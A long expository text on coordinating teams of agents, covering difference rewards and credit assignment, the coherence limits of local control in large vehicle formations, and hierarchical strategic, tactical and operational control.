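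Difference rewards would also keep selfish drivers from abandoning the best assignment in the road network. A driver on a narrow road with $x$ drivers would be penalised for their own $x/100$ minutes of travel and for the hundredth of a minute's delay they cause each of the other $x-1$ drivers, a total of $(2x-1)/100$ minutes. Under the best assignment, each narrow road carries 2,250 drivers, so the penalty is 44.99 minutes, just under the 45 for the wide road. One more driver would raise it to 45.01, so nobody gains by switching. Economists would recognise the penalty for delaying others as a toll equal to the harm each driver does to the rest.

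Alignment only concerns changes by one agent at a time, so a team can still get stuck with rules that are only person-by-person optimal. In the climbing game, the term that difference rewards subtract depends only on the partner's action. If the partner acts at random, subtracting this term shifts the average reward for each of the agent's three actions by the same amount, so the safe action still has the highest average. Difference rewards also do not stop two robots from leaving North for South at the same time.

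### What a difference reward needs to know

Computing $D_i$ requires the team's scoring function, a record of what every agent did, and a list of everything in that record that agent $i$ affected. Wolpert and Tumer call this list the agent's *effect set*. Suppose one robot's visit to North leads another robot to change its route an hour later. Deleting only the visit leaves its consequences in the record, so the subtracted term would still depend on what the first robot did, and the proof would fail. Deleting the second robot's later actions as well restores alignment but makes the reward noisier, since the first robot's reward now varies with more of what the second one does. In a large team with long chains of influence, even deciding what belongs in the set requires working out what would have happened if an agent had chosen differently.

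Wolpert and Tumer had to approximate in their simulations of data networks with 5 to 18 routers. They treated all the traffic bound for one destination as a single effect set, so each routing agent's reward was based on the difference between the total cost and what it would have been without that traffic. Routers that knew the loads on the whole network and sent each packet by the lowest-cost path incurred costs up to 32% higher than the agents with these rewards. In one network with heavy traffic, adding links raised the lowest-cost-path routers' cost per packet from 72.0 to 87.4, as in Braess's example, while the cost with difference rewards rose only from 72.3 to 73.4.

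The routers used a very simple learning method, though, and to imitate a better one, Wolpert and Tumer let an algorithm that knew every load make some of the decisions. The main results come from a setting halfway between no help and full control by that algorithm. Without any help, the learning routers did about as well as shortest-path routing on the network just described and worse on a larger one. The simulations are therefore better evidence for the reward itself than for routers' ability to learn from it with the information they normally have.

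### Credit in teams that learn

A fully shared reward is aligned and needs no effect sets, but it is hard to learn from because of *credit assignment*, the problem of working out whose actions contributed to a result. Suppose 100 agents each choose a right or a wrong action at random, and each receives the total number of right choices as its reward. One agent's choice changes that total by 1, while the other 99 agents' choices make it vary with a standard deviation of about 5. The agent would have to try each action about 200 times to tell them apart with reasonable confidence. With a difference reward, it would receive 1 for the right action and 0 for the wrong one, so trying each action once would be enough.

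*Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects* generalises the idea. A designer can subtract any quantity that does not depend on the agent's own action without losing alignment, but some quantities remove more noise than others. Under mild approximations, subtracting the team's result averaged over the agent's possible actions gives the clearest signal. This also helps when it is hard to imagine the team without the agent, because the designer compares the agent's action with an average of its possible actions instead of with its absence.

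A simpler remedy is to mix some self-interest into the shared reward. In *The Importance of Credo in Multiagent Learning*, Radke, Larson and Brecht (2023) gave each agent a "credo", a set of weights on its own reward and on the average rewards of its small team and of the whole population. They tested this in the game Cleanup, where six agents, split into three teams of two, share a river and an orchard. An agent earns a point for each apple it picks, but apples grow only if some agents clean the river, which earns nothing directly.

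Entirely selfish agents did worst, but surprisingly, agents with a fully shared reward did not do best. They averaged 230.3 points per episode, while agents that put 20% of the weight on their own reward and 80% on everyone's averaged 305.5, or 33% more. In typical runs, the agents with a fully shared reward settled into four cleaners and two pickers, although two cleaners could keep the river clean enough for four pickers. The agents with 20% self-interest found this better division. Agents that put most of the weight on their two-member team did nearly as well.

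Radke and colleagues compared the populations on the fully shared reward, so agents that maximised it perfectly would have scored at least as high as any others. The shortfall came from how the agents learned, so the result is not an argument for selfishness. They suggest that credit assignment becomes harder as more agents share a reward, although they did not test this explanation separately. The arithmetic is consistent with it. Under full sharing, an agent gets a sixth of a point for any apple, whoever picks it. With 20% self-interest, it gets a third of a point for its own apples and about 0.13 for anyone else's, so the benefit of picking is much easier to detect.

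Self-interest did not help in their other test, in which 25 agents repeatedly played the prisoner's dilemma, a game where each player can give up some reward to give the other player a larger one. Agents with a fully shared reward learned to cooperate with everyone, the best possible result, while entirely selfish agents learned never to cooperate. The choice in that game is simple enough that agents learn it well from a shared reward, so adding self-interest only gives them a reason not to cooperate.

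### Language-model agents with separate roles

Credit is harder to assign in teams of language-model agents because the agents do different jobs and influence one another through long passages of text. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, treats dividing credit among agents as a further problem on top of the older one of dividing it over time. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) adds that credit must also be divided among roles, messages, tool calls, and the decisions of an orchestrator, the agent that decides whether to create other agents and what they should do. It finds the least research on assigning credit to individual messages and to the orchestrator's decisions.

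Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration*, applied a difference reward to a team of two. A Thinker writes reasoning about a mathematics problem, and a Solver reads it and gives the answer. To measure the Thinker's contribution, they also had the Solver answer without the reasoning. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, the Thinker's reward before rescaling is as follows.

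| Solver's answer with the Thinker's text | Solver's answer alone | Thinker's shared reward | Thinker's difference reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 1 | 0 |
| Right | Wrong | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong | Right | 0 | −1 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | 0 |

With a shared reward, a Thinker paired with a strong Solver receives the full reward for text that makes no difference to the answer, and training reinforces that text. A difference reward gives that text no credit. It also distinguishes a Thinker that made a right answer wrong from one that failed to correct a wrong answer.

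The measured benefit was small. With one standard training algorithm, difference rewards raised accuracy on a set of 500 problems by 1.0 to 2.2 percentage points over a shared reward for all four models tested. Each figure comes from a single run, and a score near 75% on 500 problems has a standard error of about 1.9 points from chance alone. Results on other problem sets were mixed. On a small set of competition problems, one model gained 10 points and another lost 12.5. With a different training algorithm, one model fell from 87.0% to 84.4% on the 500 problems. Difference rewards also require more computation because the Solver has to answer again without help, and the comparison did not account for this.

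The Solver has no equivalent reward, because without it the team gives no answer. Li, Tian and colleagues instead rewarded it on a mix of its results with and without the Thinker. They also had the two agents grade themselves and each other, but let the grades shift the reward only slightly so that a wrong answer always counted against both. This second method did about as well as the shared reward on most of the problem sets.

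Removing one agent and rerunning the rest takes a lot of computation in longer chains of agents and tools. Wu, Sarthi and colleagues (2025), in *Optimas*, instead trained a model to predict how much each component's output would help the final result. To gather examples, they ran a system as far as one component, took two different outputs from it, ran the remaining steps several times with each, and recorded which output led to the better average result. The trained model then scored that component's outputs, and the component could improve against this local score without running the whole system each time.

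This method beat the best competing method by an average of 11.92% across five systems, on tasks such as recommending products and answering medical questions, with gains from 1.8% to 22.1%. Much seems to depend on how the local score is made. Given two outputs of a component, the trained scores ranked the one that led to the better final result higher 78% of the time. GPT-4o, prompted with 20 examples and asked to judge the outputs, did so only about half the time, no better than chance. A designer who has a language model grade each agent's subtask may therefore be giving the agents goals almost unrelated to the team's.

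Even a good local score becomes outdated as other components change. An output that suited the next component may not suit it after that component changes, and a changed component sends later ones inputs that their scores were never trained on. Wu and colleagues therefore kept retraining the scores on small batches of new examples. They also accepted a change to a component only if it improved the whole system's result on a separate set of test cases. They proved only that this method converges to a person-by-person optimal system, which may still fall short of the best one.

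## Why control by neighbours alone can fail in large groups

The failures described so far can occur with just two or three agents, but another kind appears as a group grows, even if every agent has a suitable goal and follows a sensible rule. Suppose a long line of vehicles should travel at one speed with equal gaps, and each vehicle watches only the vehicles directly ahead and behind. Every gap may look acceptable while the line as a whole slowly stretches and shrinks by a large amount. Bamieh, Jovanović and colleagues (2011) proved in *Coherence in Large-Scale Networks* that, under certain assumptions, no local rule prevents this in a long line. They use "coherence" to mean how closely a formation moves like a solid object. This meaning is narrower than the 1985 definition but fits it when the team's objective is to hold formation.

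### Errors between neighbours and across the whole line

Let $x_k$ be how far vehicle $k$ is from its proper place in the formation, and $v_k$ how far its speed is from the intended speed. A typical local rule sets the vehicle's acceleration to

$$u_k = (x_{k+1}-x_k)+(x_{k-1}-x_k)+(v_{k+1}-v_k)+(v_{k-1}-v_k).$$

The first two terms push the vehicle towards the midpoint between its neighbours, and the last two match its speed to theirs. Every term is a difference, so a radar that measures the neighbours' distance and relative speed is enough. Small random disturbances, such as gusts of wind, also push each vehicle independently.

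Bamieh and colleagues distinguish two errors. The *local error* is the difference between the actual and intended gap between two neighbours. The *long-range error* is this difference for the two vehicles farthest apart, so it reflects the shape of the whole formation. To avoid treating the ends separately, the researchers close the line into a ring, where each vehicle is farthest from the one halfway round. They measure both errors by their variance, the average squared error.

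The table gives typical errors (the square root of the variance), calculated from their formulas in arbitrary units, with every correction and random push set to strength 1. An *absolute* measurement compares a vehicle with a fixed common standard instead of with its neighbours.

| Vehicles | Gap error, relative measurements only | Long-range error, relative measurements only | Long-range error, absolute speed added | Long-range error, absolute position and speed added |
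|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.4 | 18 | 2.4 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 51 | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| 200 | 2.9 | 144 | 5.0 | 0.5 |

When vehicles have only relative measurements, the long-range variance grows like $M^3$, where $M$ is the number of vehicles. Doubling the number of vehicles multiplies the variance by eight and the typical error by about 2.8. Tegling, Mitra and colleagues (2017), in *On Fundamental Limitations of Dynamic Feedback Control in Regular Large-Scale Networks*, found the same cubic growth in simulations of open lines of 20 to 200 vehicles, so the ring does not cause it.

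The gap error grows too, though much more slowly. If the vehicles have no absolute measurements, its variance grows like $M$ in a line and like $\log M$ in a flat grid, so no fixed spacing is wide enough for lines of every length. Bamieh and colleagues write that the lack of coherence is not a safety issue because neighbouring vehicles keep their distance well, but by their own calculations, that holds for every length of line only if the vehicles have at least one absolute measurement.

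### Lines, grids and blocks

A simpler problem helps to explain these growth rates. In *consensus*, or simple averaging, each agent holds a number and repeatedly moves it towards its neighbours' numbers, while small random changes disturb it. Computers that share work can behave like this when each one passes jobs to less busy neighbours and new jobs arrive at random. The difference between neighbours stays bounded, but along a line of agents these differences add up like the steps of a random walk. The variance of the difference between two distant agents' numbers therefore grows in proportion to the number of links between them.

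In a grid, many chains of neighbours connect any two agents, and these hold the agents together better than a single chain would. Electrical resistance between distant points follows a similar pattern. It grows in proportion to distance along a line of identical resistors, but only logarithmically across a sheet of them. In a solid block it stays bounded because the current has many parallel paths.

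| What each agent measures | Line | Grid | Three-dimensional block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging: differences from neighbours | $M$ | $\log M$ | bounded |
| Vehicles: relative position and relative speed | $M^3$ | $M$ | $M^{1/3}$ |
| Vehicles: one of the two absolute | $M$ | $\log M$ | bounded |
| Vehicles: both absolute | bounded | bounded | bounded |

The entries show how the long-range variance grows with the total number of agents. Vehicles do worse than averaging agents because they control only their acceleration, so errors can build up in speed and then again in position. If vehicles have only relative measurements, the variance stays bounded only in a network of five or more dimensions. A communication network can have that many dimensions, because its dimension describes who is linked to whom, but a network of vehicles that can see only their physical neighbours cannot.

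### Motion like an accordion

Bamieh and colleagues simulated 100 vehicles that used only relative measurements. The gaps between vehicles looked well controlled up close, but the formation as a whole slowly lengthened and shortened like an accordion.

Local control is good at removing small, quick disturbances but bad at removing large, slow ones. Suppose a long stretch of the line is slightly compressed. A vehicle in the middle is too close to the vehicles ahead and behind by almost the same amount, so the two corrections nearly cancel and it barely reacts. Its neighbours are also drifting at almost the same speed, so the rule's speed terms do little to slow the drift. A vehicle that has strayed alone, however, gets a strong correction from both sides.

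The same reasoning explains why the variance grows as $M^3$. In a wave of compression as long as the whole line, neighbours' errors differ by roughly $1/M$ of the wave's height. Each vehicle reacts to the difference between two such differences, which is only about $1/M^2$ of the height. The position and speed corrections are therefore both weaker by a factor of $M^2$. The variance is inversely proportional to their product, which contributes a factor of $M^4$. The independent pushes on the $M$ vehicles partly cancel, which removes one factor of $M$ and leaves $M^3$. If the vehicles can measure their absolute speed, only the position correction is weak, and the variance grows as $M^2/M = M$.

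### Why a better local rule does not help

A poor result with one rule might only reflect a bad choice of rule, so Bamieh and colleagues proved lower limits on the error for a whole class of rules. In this class, all vehicles use the same rule and treat the two sides alike. Each vehicle looks at a fixed number of neighbours, however long the line becomes, and its correction is a weighted sum of its current measurements. In formations with more than one dimension, vehicles must also correct each direction separately. Looking at ten neighbours on each side instead of one can reduce the error, but the variance still grows like $M^3$.

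The proof also depends on a limit on *control effort*, the average squared size of the corrections. For averaging in a line, strengthening the corrections in proportion to $M$ would keep the long-range error bounded. For vehicles with only relative measurements, the lower limit on the variance is proportional to $(M/W)^3$, where $W$ is the permitted effort. To keep the variance bounded, the effort would have to grow at least in proportion to the length of the line, and no real engine or brake could keep increasing its effort indefinitely.

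Simple forms of memory do not solve the problem either. Tegling and colleagues let each vehicle store one running quantity based on past errors and share it with its neighbours. With only relative measurements, the variance still grew like $M^3$. Some of these rules also made the formation unstable once it passed a certain size. Tegling and colleagues conjecture that no fixed number of stored quantities would remove the growth, but they have not proved it.

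### What a shared reference supplies

If each vehicle has data on its absolute position and speed, it can detect that it is out of place even when its neighbours are off by the same amount. The corrections then no longer cancel in a compressed stretch, and the long-range error stays bounded no matter how many vehicles join.

Real vehicles often have part of this information already. A speedometer measures absolute speed, and drag has a similar effect because it slows a vehicle whatever its neighbours are doing. The cubic growth therefore applies to vehicles with neither, and growth for ordinary road vehicles should be closer to linear in $M$.

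A vehicle that can measure either its absolute position or its absolute speed can estimate the other. With a speedometer and a memory, it can estimate how far it has travelled by adding up its speed over time. Small errors make the vehicles' estimates drift apart, but they can limit this by averaging their estimates with their neighbours'. Tegling and colleagues showed that this keeps the variance bounded in theory, though they warn that measurement noise can undo much of the benefit. A vehicle can also work out its speed from changes in its position. *On the Coherence of Large-Scale Networks with Distributed PI and PD Control* (Tegling and Sandberg, 2017) gives the example of a lead vehicle that broadcasts its position to the whole line. Each follower then calculates its own position, and a control rule that also uses the rate of change of position keeps the error bounded without speedometers.

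The broadcast matters more here than the leader. *Scalability and Fragility in Bounded-Degree Consensus Networks* (2019) reports simulations in which groups of 20 and 100 vehicles without a leader recovered from one vehicle's braking in less than 20 seconds. With an independent lead vehicle and no broadcast, recovery took nearly 4 times as long in the smaller group and about 20 times as long in the larger one. The leader's motion reached most vehicles only through other vehicles, so the leader did not give them a common standard.

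A vehicle that broadcasts its position gives no orders, and satellite positioning or roadside markers could supply the same reference without a leading agent. The vehicles need to know the intended speed and their own places in the line, but a designer can set both in a joint rule before they set off. The theorem is therefore evidence that a large group needs shared information, but it does not show whether the group also needs a coordinator with authority.

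### When a disturbance grows along the line

Engineers have long studied another failure of vehicle lines, *string instability*, in which a disturbance grows as it passes from one vehicle to the next. If every follower brakes 5% harder than the vehicle ahead, the 50th follower brakes more than 11 times as hard as the leader, so a single disturbance can directly threaten safety. The accordion motion comes from small pushes on all the vehicles and can occur without string instability. Bamieh and colleagues demonstrated this by repeating their simulation with random pushes on the first vehicle only. Quick disturbances faded after a few vehicles, and slower ones travelled farther before fading.

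Designers sometimes accept string instability in short lines of vehicles. *Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control with Constant Distance Gaps for Retrofitted Legacy Vehicles* (2026) prioritizes small gaps, even though overshoots in speed and acceleration are expected to grow along the line. It measures how much the peak acceleration demanded rises from one vehicle to the next, since this determines how many vehicles can follow before one has to exceed its physical limits.

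Mudhangulla and Anubi (2026), in *Generalized String-Stability Criteria for Consensus Protocols*, propose that each follower must use data from at least two of the vehicles ahead to avoid the problem. Two are enough if the designer chooses suitable correction strengths. They assume identical vehicles, fixed one-way links, perfect communication and a disturbance that comes from the leader. In their equations, when a very slow disturbance moves one predecessor, a follower that uses data from $r$ predecessors moves $1/r$ as much, so the disturbance passes on at full strength with one predecessor and at half strength with two.

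The result depends on this definition, which Mudhangulla and Anubi acknowledge differs from the classical one. The factor $1/r$ describes the influence of one predecessor, but a follower responds to all $r$ of them together. If the two vehicles ahead are both a metre out of place, the follower will end up a metre out of place as well. Suppose vehicles match both position and speed, using the correction strengths from the paper's simulations. Under the paper's equations, some slow oscillations can then grow by about 2% per vehicle, or roughly threefold over 50 vehicles, even when each follower responds to two predecessors. Two predecessors are therefore sufficient under the new definition, but they do not guarantee that a disturbance from the leader fades in the classical sense.

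### Designs that change the assumptions

Hansson and Tegling (2025), in *Closed-loop design for scalable performance of vehicular formations*, still use only relative measurements but combine them differently, in a design they call *serial consensus*. The conventional rule corrects position and speed in parallel, whereas serial consensus makes the formation behave like two averaging systems, one feeding into the other. Each vehicle adds its speed to its position error relative to its neighbours, and the vehicles average these sums. Once the sums agree, the positions settle by simple averaging. Each vehicle must know its neighbours' position errors as well as its own, so neighbours send each other one extra measurement, which gives each vehicle information from up to two links away.

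Serial consensus works over one-way links as long as at least one vehicle can reach every other through a chain of links. It guarantees string stability and limits the error during recovery from a disturbance, whatever the formation's size. By contrast, *Scale Fragilities in Localized Consensus Dynamics* (2022) proves that when agents must also coordinate their acceleration, a conventional rule with fixed settings eventually becomes unstable as a network with only local links grows.

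This is consistent with the 2011 theorem, which concerns holding formation under constant random pushes rather than recovering from a disturbance. The theorem covers the serial rule if neighbours influence each other equally. In that case, Bamieh and colleagues' formula gives a long-range variance that grows like $M^5$ in a line, even faster than with the conventional rule. Serial consensus may therefore suit a formation recovering from occasional jolts, but it does not replace a shared reference when every vehicle is constantly disturbed.

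In *Compositional design for time-varying and nonlinear coordination*, Hansson and Tegling (2025) drop the assumptions that the rule is fixed and that its corrections are simple weighted sums. Their design allows links that come and go, engines with limited power and, in one of its two stages, delayed messages. In a simulation of 20 vehicles whose links kept weakening and cutting out, the design brought the vehicles into formation, while a conventional rule produced extreme oscillations. In another simulation, vehicles settled smoothly although they received satellite speed data late and at irregular times, so a shared reference can be useful even when it is out of date. Hansson and Tegling prove only eventual agreement and leave guarantees that hold equally for every group size to future work.

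Other designs do without symmetry or fixed correction strengths. *Optimal Control of Vehicular Formations with Nearest Neighbor Interactions* (2011) reports that vehicles can hold a large formation significantly better if they respond differently to the vehicles ahead and behind. In *A Cooperative Implementation of Mesh Stability in Vehicular Platoons* (2026), the correction strengths differ between vehicles and increase with the length of the line, though less than proportionally. This design prevents string instability, but each vehicle's settings depend on how many others are in the line, which it cannot determine from its neighbours' gaps and speeds.

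## What the strategic, tactical and operational layers each decide

A designer can fix the intended speed and spacing of a line of vehicles before they set off, but most teams have to keep revising their plans, and some decisions far more often than others. A delivery company might buy robots once a year, move them between districts every few hours and steer them around obstacles every second. Hierarchical control often gives these decisions to separate layers. The *strategic layer* sets goals and divides resources over the longest period. The *tactical layer* turns those goals into assignments and schedules, and the *operational layer* acts from moment to moment on local information.

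The layers differ in how far ahead they look, how often they decide, how much detail they see and what they may change. For the delivery company, the division might look like this:

| | Strategic layer | Tactical layer | Operational layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks ahead | A year or more | A day | A few minutes |
| Decides | Every few months | Every hour | Every second |
| Sees | Total demand and capacity | The queue in each district | Nearby orders, streets and obstacles |
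| May change | Size of the fleet, regular quotas for districts | Loans between districts, charging times | Next order, route, speed |

The timescales are relative, so in a short simulation the strategic layer may decide every five steps. Each layer takes the decisions of the layer above as given and leaves details it cannot observe to the layer below.

### Twelve robots and three districts

Suppose the company has twelve robots, and each can deliver 10 orders an hour. Every hour, customers place 60 orders in district A, 30 in B and 30 in C. Each robot has to pick one district for the whole hour, and customers cancel any order that doesn't arrive by the end of that hour.

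If every robot heads for the longest queue, all twelve go to A. They deliver 60 orders and then have nothing to do, while B and C get no deliveries. If the strategic layer instead sets quotas of six robots for A and three each for B and C, the team delivers 120 orders.

| Orders in A, B, C | Robots in A, B, C | Orders delivered |
|---|---|---|
| 60, 30, 30 | 12, 0, 0 | 60 |
| 60, 30, 30 | 6, 3, 3 | 120 |
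| 30, 60, 30 | 6, 3, 3 | 90 |
| 30, 60, 30 | 3, 6, 3 | 120 |

When demand shifts from A to B, the old quotas leave three robots idle in A and 30 customers in B without their orders. The tactical layer can get all 120 orders filled by lending the idle robots to B. The quotas stay the same, so the robots go back when demand returns to normal. If the shift lasts for months, the strategic layer should change the quotas.

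If demand rose to 60, 60 and 30 orders, lending robots would not be enough, because twelve robots can deliver only 120 of the 150 orders wherever they are sent. The tactical layer could choose which orders to leave undelivered and report the shortage, but only the strategic layer could buy three more robots. Neither layer needs information about a robot's detour around a parked van.

The example shows why someone has to make these decisions at different speeds, but it doesn't show that the robots need a superior. A designer could write the quotas into a joint rule in advance. The rule could even cover the loan, if the robots were numbered and could all see the three queues.

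### From company budgets to factory schedules

The three layers come from the study of business management. Anthony (1964), in *Framework for Analysis*, divided the planning and control of a company into three processes. Strategic planning changes the company's objectives, its resources and the policies for using them. Management control ensures that managers obtain and use resources effectively within those objectives and policies. Technical control covers activities, such as keeping stock, where the best use of resources can be roughly calculated. Anthony renamed the third process operational control in his 1965 book, and later writers on production renamed the second tactical planning.

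The original boundary between the tactical and operational layers depended on whether a decision needed a manager's judgement, as well as on time scale. A legal department makes decisions every day, but no formula gives the right amount of legal work, so a manager has to judge it. Anthony expected the boundary to move as techniques improved, and noted that linear programming had already replaced the foreman's intuition in setting some production schedules.

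*Hierarchical integration of production planning and scheduling* (Hax and Meal, 1973; published as a book chapter in 1975) applied the idea to factories. *Hierarchical Production Planning* (Bitran and Tirupati, 1989) illustrates the method with a luggage manufacturer. All suitcases of one size form a product *type*. Within a type, suitcases with the same frame form a *family*, because workers can switch between them without setting up the machines again. The *items* in a family differ in details such as colour.

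Strategic decisions, such as where to build a plant and which equipment to buy, come first. The tactical layer then makes an *aggregate plan*, which states only totals for each type, usually for a whole year so that it covers seasonal changes. A simple version chooses production $X_{it}$ and stock $I_{it}$ for each type $i$ and period $t$, along with regular hours $R_t$ and overtime $O_t$, to minimise

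$$\sum_{i,t}\left(c_{it}X_{it}+h_{it}I_{it}\right)+\sum_t\left(r_tR_t+o_tO_t\right),$$

where $c$, $h$, $r$ and $o$ are the costs of a unit of each. The plan must meet demand $d_{it}$, so $I_{i,t-1}+X_{it}-I_{it}=d_{it}$. It must also fit the available labour. If a unit of type $i$ takes $m_i$ hours, then $\sum_i m_iX_{it}\le R_t+O_t$, and both kinds of hours have upper limits.

The operational layer divides each type's total among families that are about to run out, and then among items. One method is to choose batch sizes $Y_j$ that add up to the planned total and minimise $\sum_j s_jd_j/Y_j$, where $s_j$ is the cost of setting up for family $j$ and $d_j$ is its annual demand. Suppose the aggregate plan calls for 1,500 suitcases this month but doesn't set the split between two families, which have equal set-up costs and sell 14,400 and 3,600 a year. Batches in proportion to sales would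 be 1,200 and 300, which implies 24 set-ups a year. The formula gives 1,000 and 500, or about 22 set-ups a year, provided the first family has enough stock to cover the other 200 suitcases it sells this month.

The factory carries out only the first period of the plan. It then updates its stock figures and forecasts and replans the whole year, so it never has to work out batches for individual colours ten months ahead.

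Totals are also easier to forecast than individual items. Suppose a factory sells 100 items, each with an expected demand of 100 and a typical forecast error of 20. If the errors are independent, the total of 10,000 has a typical error of 200, which is 2%, compared with 20% for a single item. The advantage shrinks if the errors tend to rise and fall together. With a correlation of 0.25 between them, the total's typical error is about 10%.

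Bitran and Tirupati describe a proposal by Gershwin (1987) for deciding how much detail each layer should include. Each layer treats anything that changes much more slowly than its own decisions as constant, and replaces anything that changes much faster with its average. If a machine works nine hours in ten, a monthly planner counts it as nine tenths of a machine. If the plan calls for an average of 90 parts an hour, the operator has to run the machine at 100 parts an hour whenever it is working. The method suits factories where different kinds of events happen at clearly different speeds. Bitran and Tirupati list systems without this separation as an open problem.

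Hierarchical planning is still in use, and Supply Chain Management Review (2025) describes a version with four levels of product detail, from a division's whole range down to single items. But splitting a plan into layers can make it worse. *Integrated versus hierarchical approach to aggregate production planning and master production scheduling* reports that one model covering both planning levels beat the two-layer version on every test problem. Where a computer can solve the full problem, layers therefore need to offer other benefits, such as better forecasts or plans managers can understand.

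The military orders the levels differently, placing the operational level between strategy and tactics. According to LeFever (2020), in *Levels of Failure*, a 1982 U.S. Army manual introduced this level to link tactical actions to strategic objectives. A soldier's tactical decisions are therefore closest to a factory's operational ones. The Australian Army Research Centre notes that military thinkers once recognised only strategy and tactics, and considers the status of the level between them largely a social construction. The U.S. Army's *Operations Change the Army’s Approach to Sustainment* now lists four levels, splitting strategy into national and theatre levels, and describes them all as conceptual, without firm boundaries.

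### What passes down and what passes up

Anthony describes a company's yearly budget as a cycle of instructions and reports. Top management sends out guidelines, and lower managers prepare estimates, which go up through the organisation for review. Once top management approves the estimates, the budget goes back down to the managers, who run their departments, report the results and have their performance appraised. Lower managers' information therefore shapes the plan before anyone carries it out. The cycle is also meant to stop managers from improving their own division's reported profit at the company's expense, an aim Anthony calls *goal congruence*.

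Strategic planning does not follow a regular schedule, because problems and opportunities arise at unpredictable times. Anthony also thought that a strategic plan usually concerns one part of a company, and that it was unrealistic to expect a master planner to keep every part at a coordinated optimum. Many computer systems instead have a strategic layer that plans for all agents at fixed intervals.

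An upper layer can give instructions in several forms, which leave the lower layer different amounts of freedom.

| Instruction | Example | What the lower layer can still choose |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Clear district B's queue by noon | Which orders to take first, and by what route |
| Limit | No more than six robots in district A | Anything within the limit |
| Budget | Thirty robot-hours for district B today | When to use the hours, and on which orders |
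| Price | A charge for each unit of electricity | How much to use, if it is worth the cost |
| Stated intent | Medicines must arrive on time, even if other orders wait | Whether to change the plan when it no longer serves its purpose |

Either limits or prices can be used to control the same quantity. In an example from Moore, neighbourhood agents in an electricity grid send forecasts to a city agent, which replies with limits on demand or with prices. Suppose two neighbourhoods would each use 500 kilowatts over the next hour, but the city has only 800. Each extra kilowatt saved costs the first neighbourhood 0.1 cents more than the one before, and the second 0.3 cents more. Equal limits of 400 kilowatts would cost them about $20 in total. At a price of 15 cents per kilowatt, the first would save 150 kilowatts and the second 50, for a total of about $15.

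The city agent doesn't need to know these costs, but it must find the right price. At 12 cents, the neighbourhoods would save only 160 kilowatts, so the agent would have to raise the price and try again. A limit guarantees the total at once. Graves (1982), in *Using Lagrangean Techniques to Solve Hierarchical Production Planning Problems*, used the same kind of price search in factory planning. He put a price on mismatches between the stock levels in the aggregate and detailed plans, and adjusted it repeatedly.

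Prices work less well when all agents respond in the same way. If the delivery company paid slightly more per order in district A, and each robot expected to be busy wherever it went, all twelve would choose A. With equal pay, they would have no reason to split six, three and three, whereas a quota sets that split directly.

A lower layer has the most freedom when it is told the intent behind its instructions, because it can then judge whether they still make sense. Agents can also share their intentions with peers. Moore describes a design by Händler (2023) in which each agent tells the others its longer-term plan and keeps to it for a while, so the others can predict what it will do without a message about every step.

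Reports to a higher layer leave out most of what the lower layer knows. In Anthony's example, managers need to know whether work is going to plan and, if not, where the problem is, but not when lot number 1007 moved from station 27 to station 28. Routine cases follow fixed rules, and only exceptions call for a manager's judgement.

How much a summary can leave out depends on the decision it has to support. After demand shifts from A to B, a report that the robots delivered 90 of 120 orders shows that there is a problem but not where it is. The tactical layer needs the figures for each district before it can arrange a loan. Total demand and capacity may be enough for deciding whether to buy more robots. The U.S. Army's *FM 3-0 Operations* (2022) similarly says that tactical operations become disconnected without context from the higher levels, and that they keep the higher levels' objectives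 realistic.

### Managers and workers that learn

Agents can also learn what instructions to give and how to follow them. In *Feudal Multi-Agent Hierarchies for Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, Ahilan and Dayan (2019) gave the team's reward only to a manager agent. The manager sets subgoals for its workers, and the workers earn rewards for reaching them, whether or not this helps the team.

In the main test, a speaker that cannot move sees which coloured landmark each listener should reach. The listeners can move but don't know their targets. In the feudal version, the speaker is the manager. The table gives average scores after training, and scores closer to zero are better. DDPG agents each learn separately from the shared reward. MADDPG agents learn from the same reward, but their training uses what all of them see and do.

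| Listeners | Landmarks | Feudal hierarchy | MADDPG | DDPG | Always going to the centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | −6.63 | −6.58 | −14.26 | −17.28 |
| 1 | 12 | −7.79 | −15.96 | −19.32 | −19.56 |
| 5 | 6 | −7.17 | −18.47 | −19.73 | −18.95 |
| 10 | 6 | −8.96 | −19.80 | −21.19 | −18.95 |

The feudal agents learned with DDPG, and adding the hierarchy more than halved the shortfall even in the smallest problem. MADDPG did equally well there, but its performance dropped far more than the feudal agents' as landmarks or listeners were added. In another test, three workers had to cover three targets without colliding. The feudal team covered more than twice as many targets as the MADDPG team, and the teams without a hierarchy collided over four times as often as the feudal team.

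Ahilan and Dayan made the manager repeat each message for eight steps of a 25-step episode. When the manager could send a new message at every step, the feudal team did about as well as MADDPG, but holding each message for one extra step improved the result greatly. MADDPG gained nothing from repeated messages. This is fairly direct evidence for letting the upper layer decide less often, at least while the workers are still learning.

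The speaker saw the colours and could send messages under all three methods, so a wider view does not explain the hierarchy's advantage. Some of the advantage probably came from a ready-made vocabulary rather than from the manager's authority. Ahilan and Dayan tied each of the manager's messages to a reward for approaching a particular landmark, whereas the other teams had to work out a code themselves.

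Later designs let the upper level develop its own instructions. In *Hierarchical Strategies for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ibrahim and Fayad, 2022), a high-level policy gives each agent a "strategy" and holds it for a fixed number of steps. Each strategy is a set of numbers whose meaning emerges in training. The resulting team won more than 95% of full games in a football simulation.

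*TAG* (Paolo, Benechehab and colleagues, 2025) goes further and uses no goals. Each level treats the level below as its environment. An upper agent steers lower ones by adding a signal to what they observe, and the lower agents learn by trial and error how to respond. In the three-level version, one top agent guides two in the middle, and each of those guides two of the four agents that act in the world. Each upper level acts once for every two steps of the level below. Observations and rewards pass upwards.

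Paolo and colleagues tested TAG with four acting agents on two simulated tasks. In Spread, the agents had to cover a set of locations without colliding. In Balance, they had to keep a system stable by coordinating their movements. The comparison methods were MAPPO, independent learners, and a single learner that controlled all four agents. The results, given as learning curves averaged over five runs, included these findings:

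- In Spread, only two of the three-level systems matched a hand-written rule that sent each agent to its own location by the shortest path.
- Two-level systems ended up about level with MAPPO and the independent learners, but learned faster.
- The single learner did poorly on both tasks, although it could see everything.

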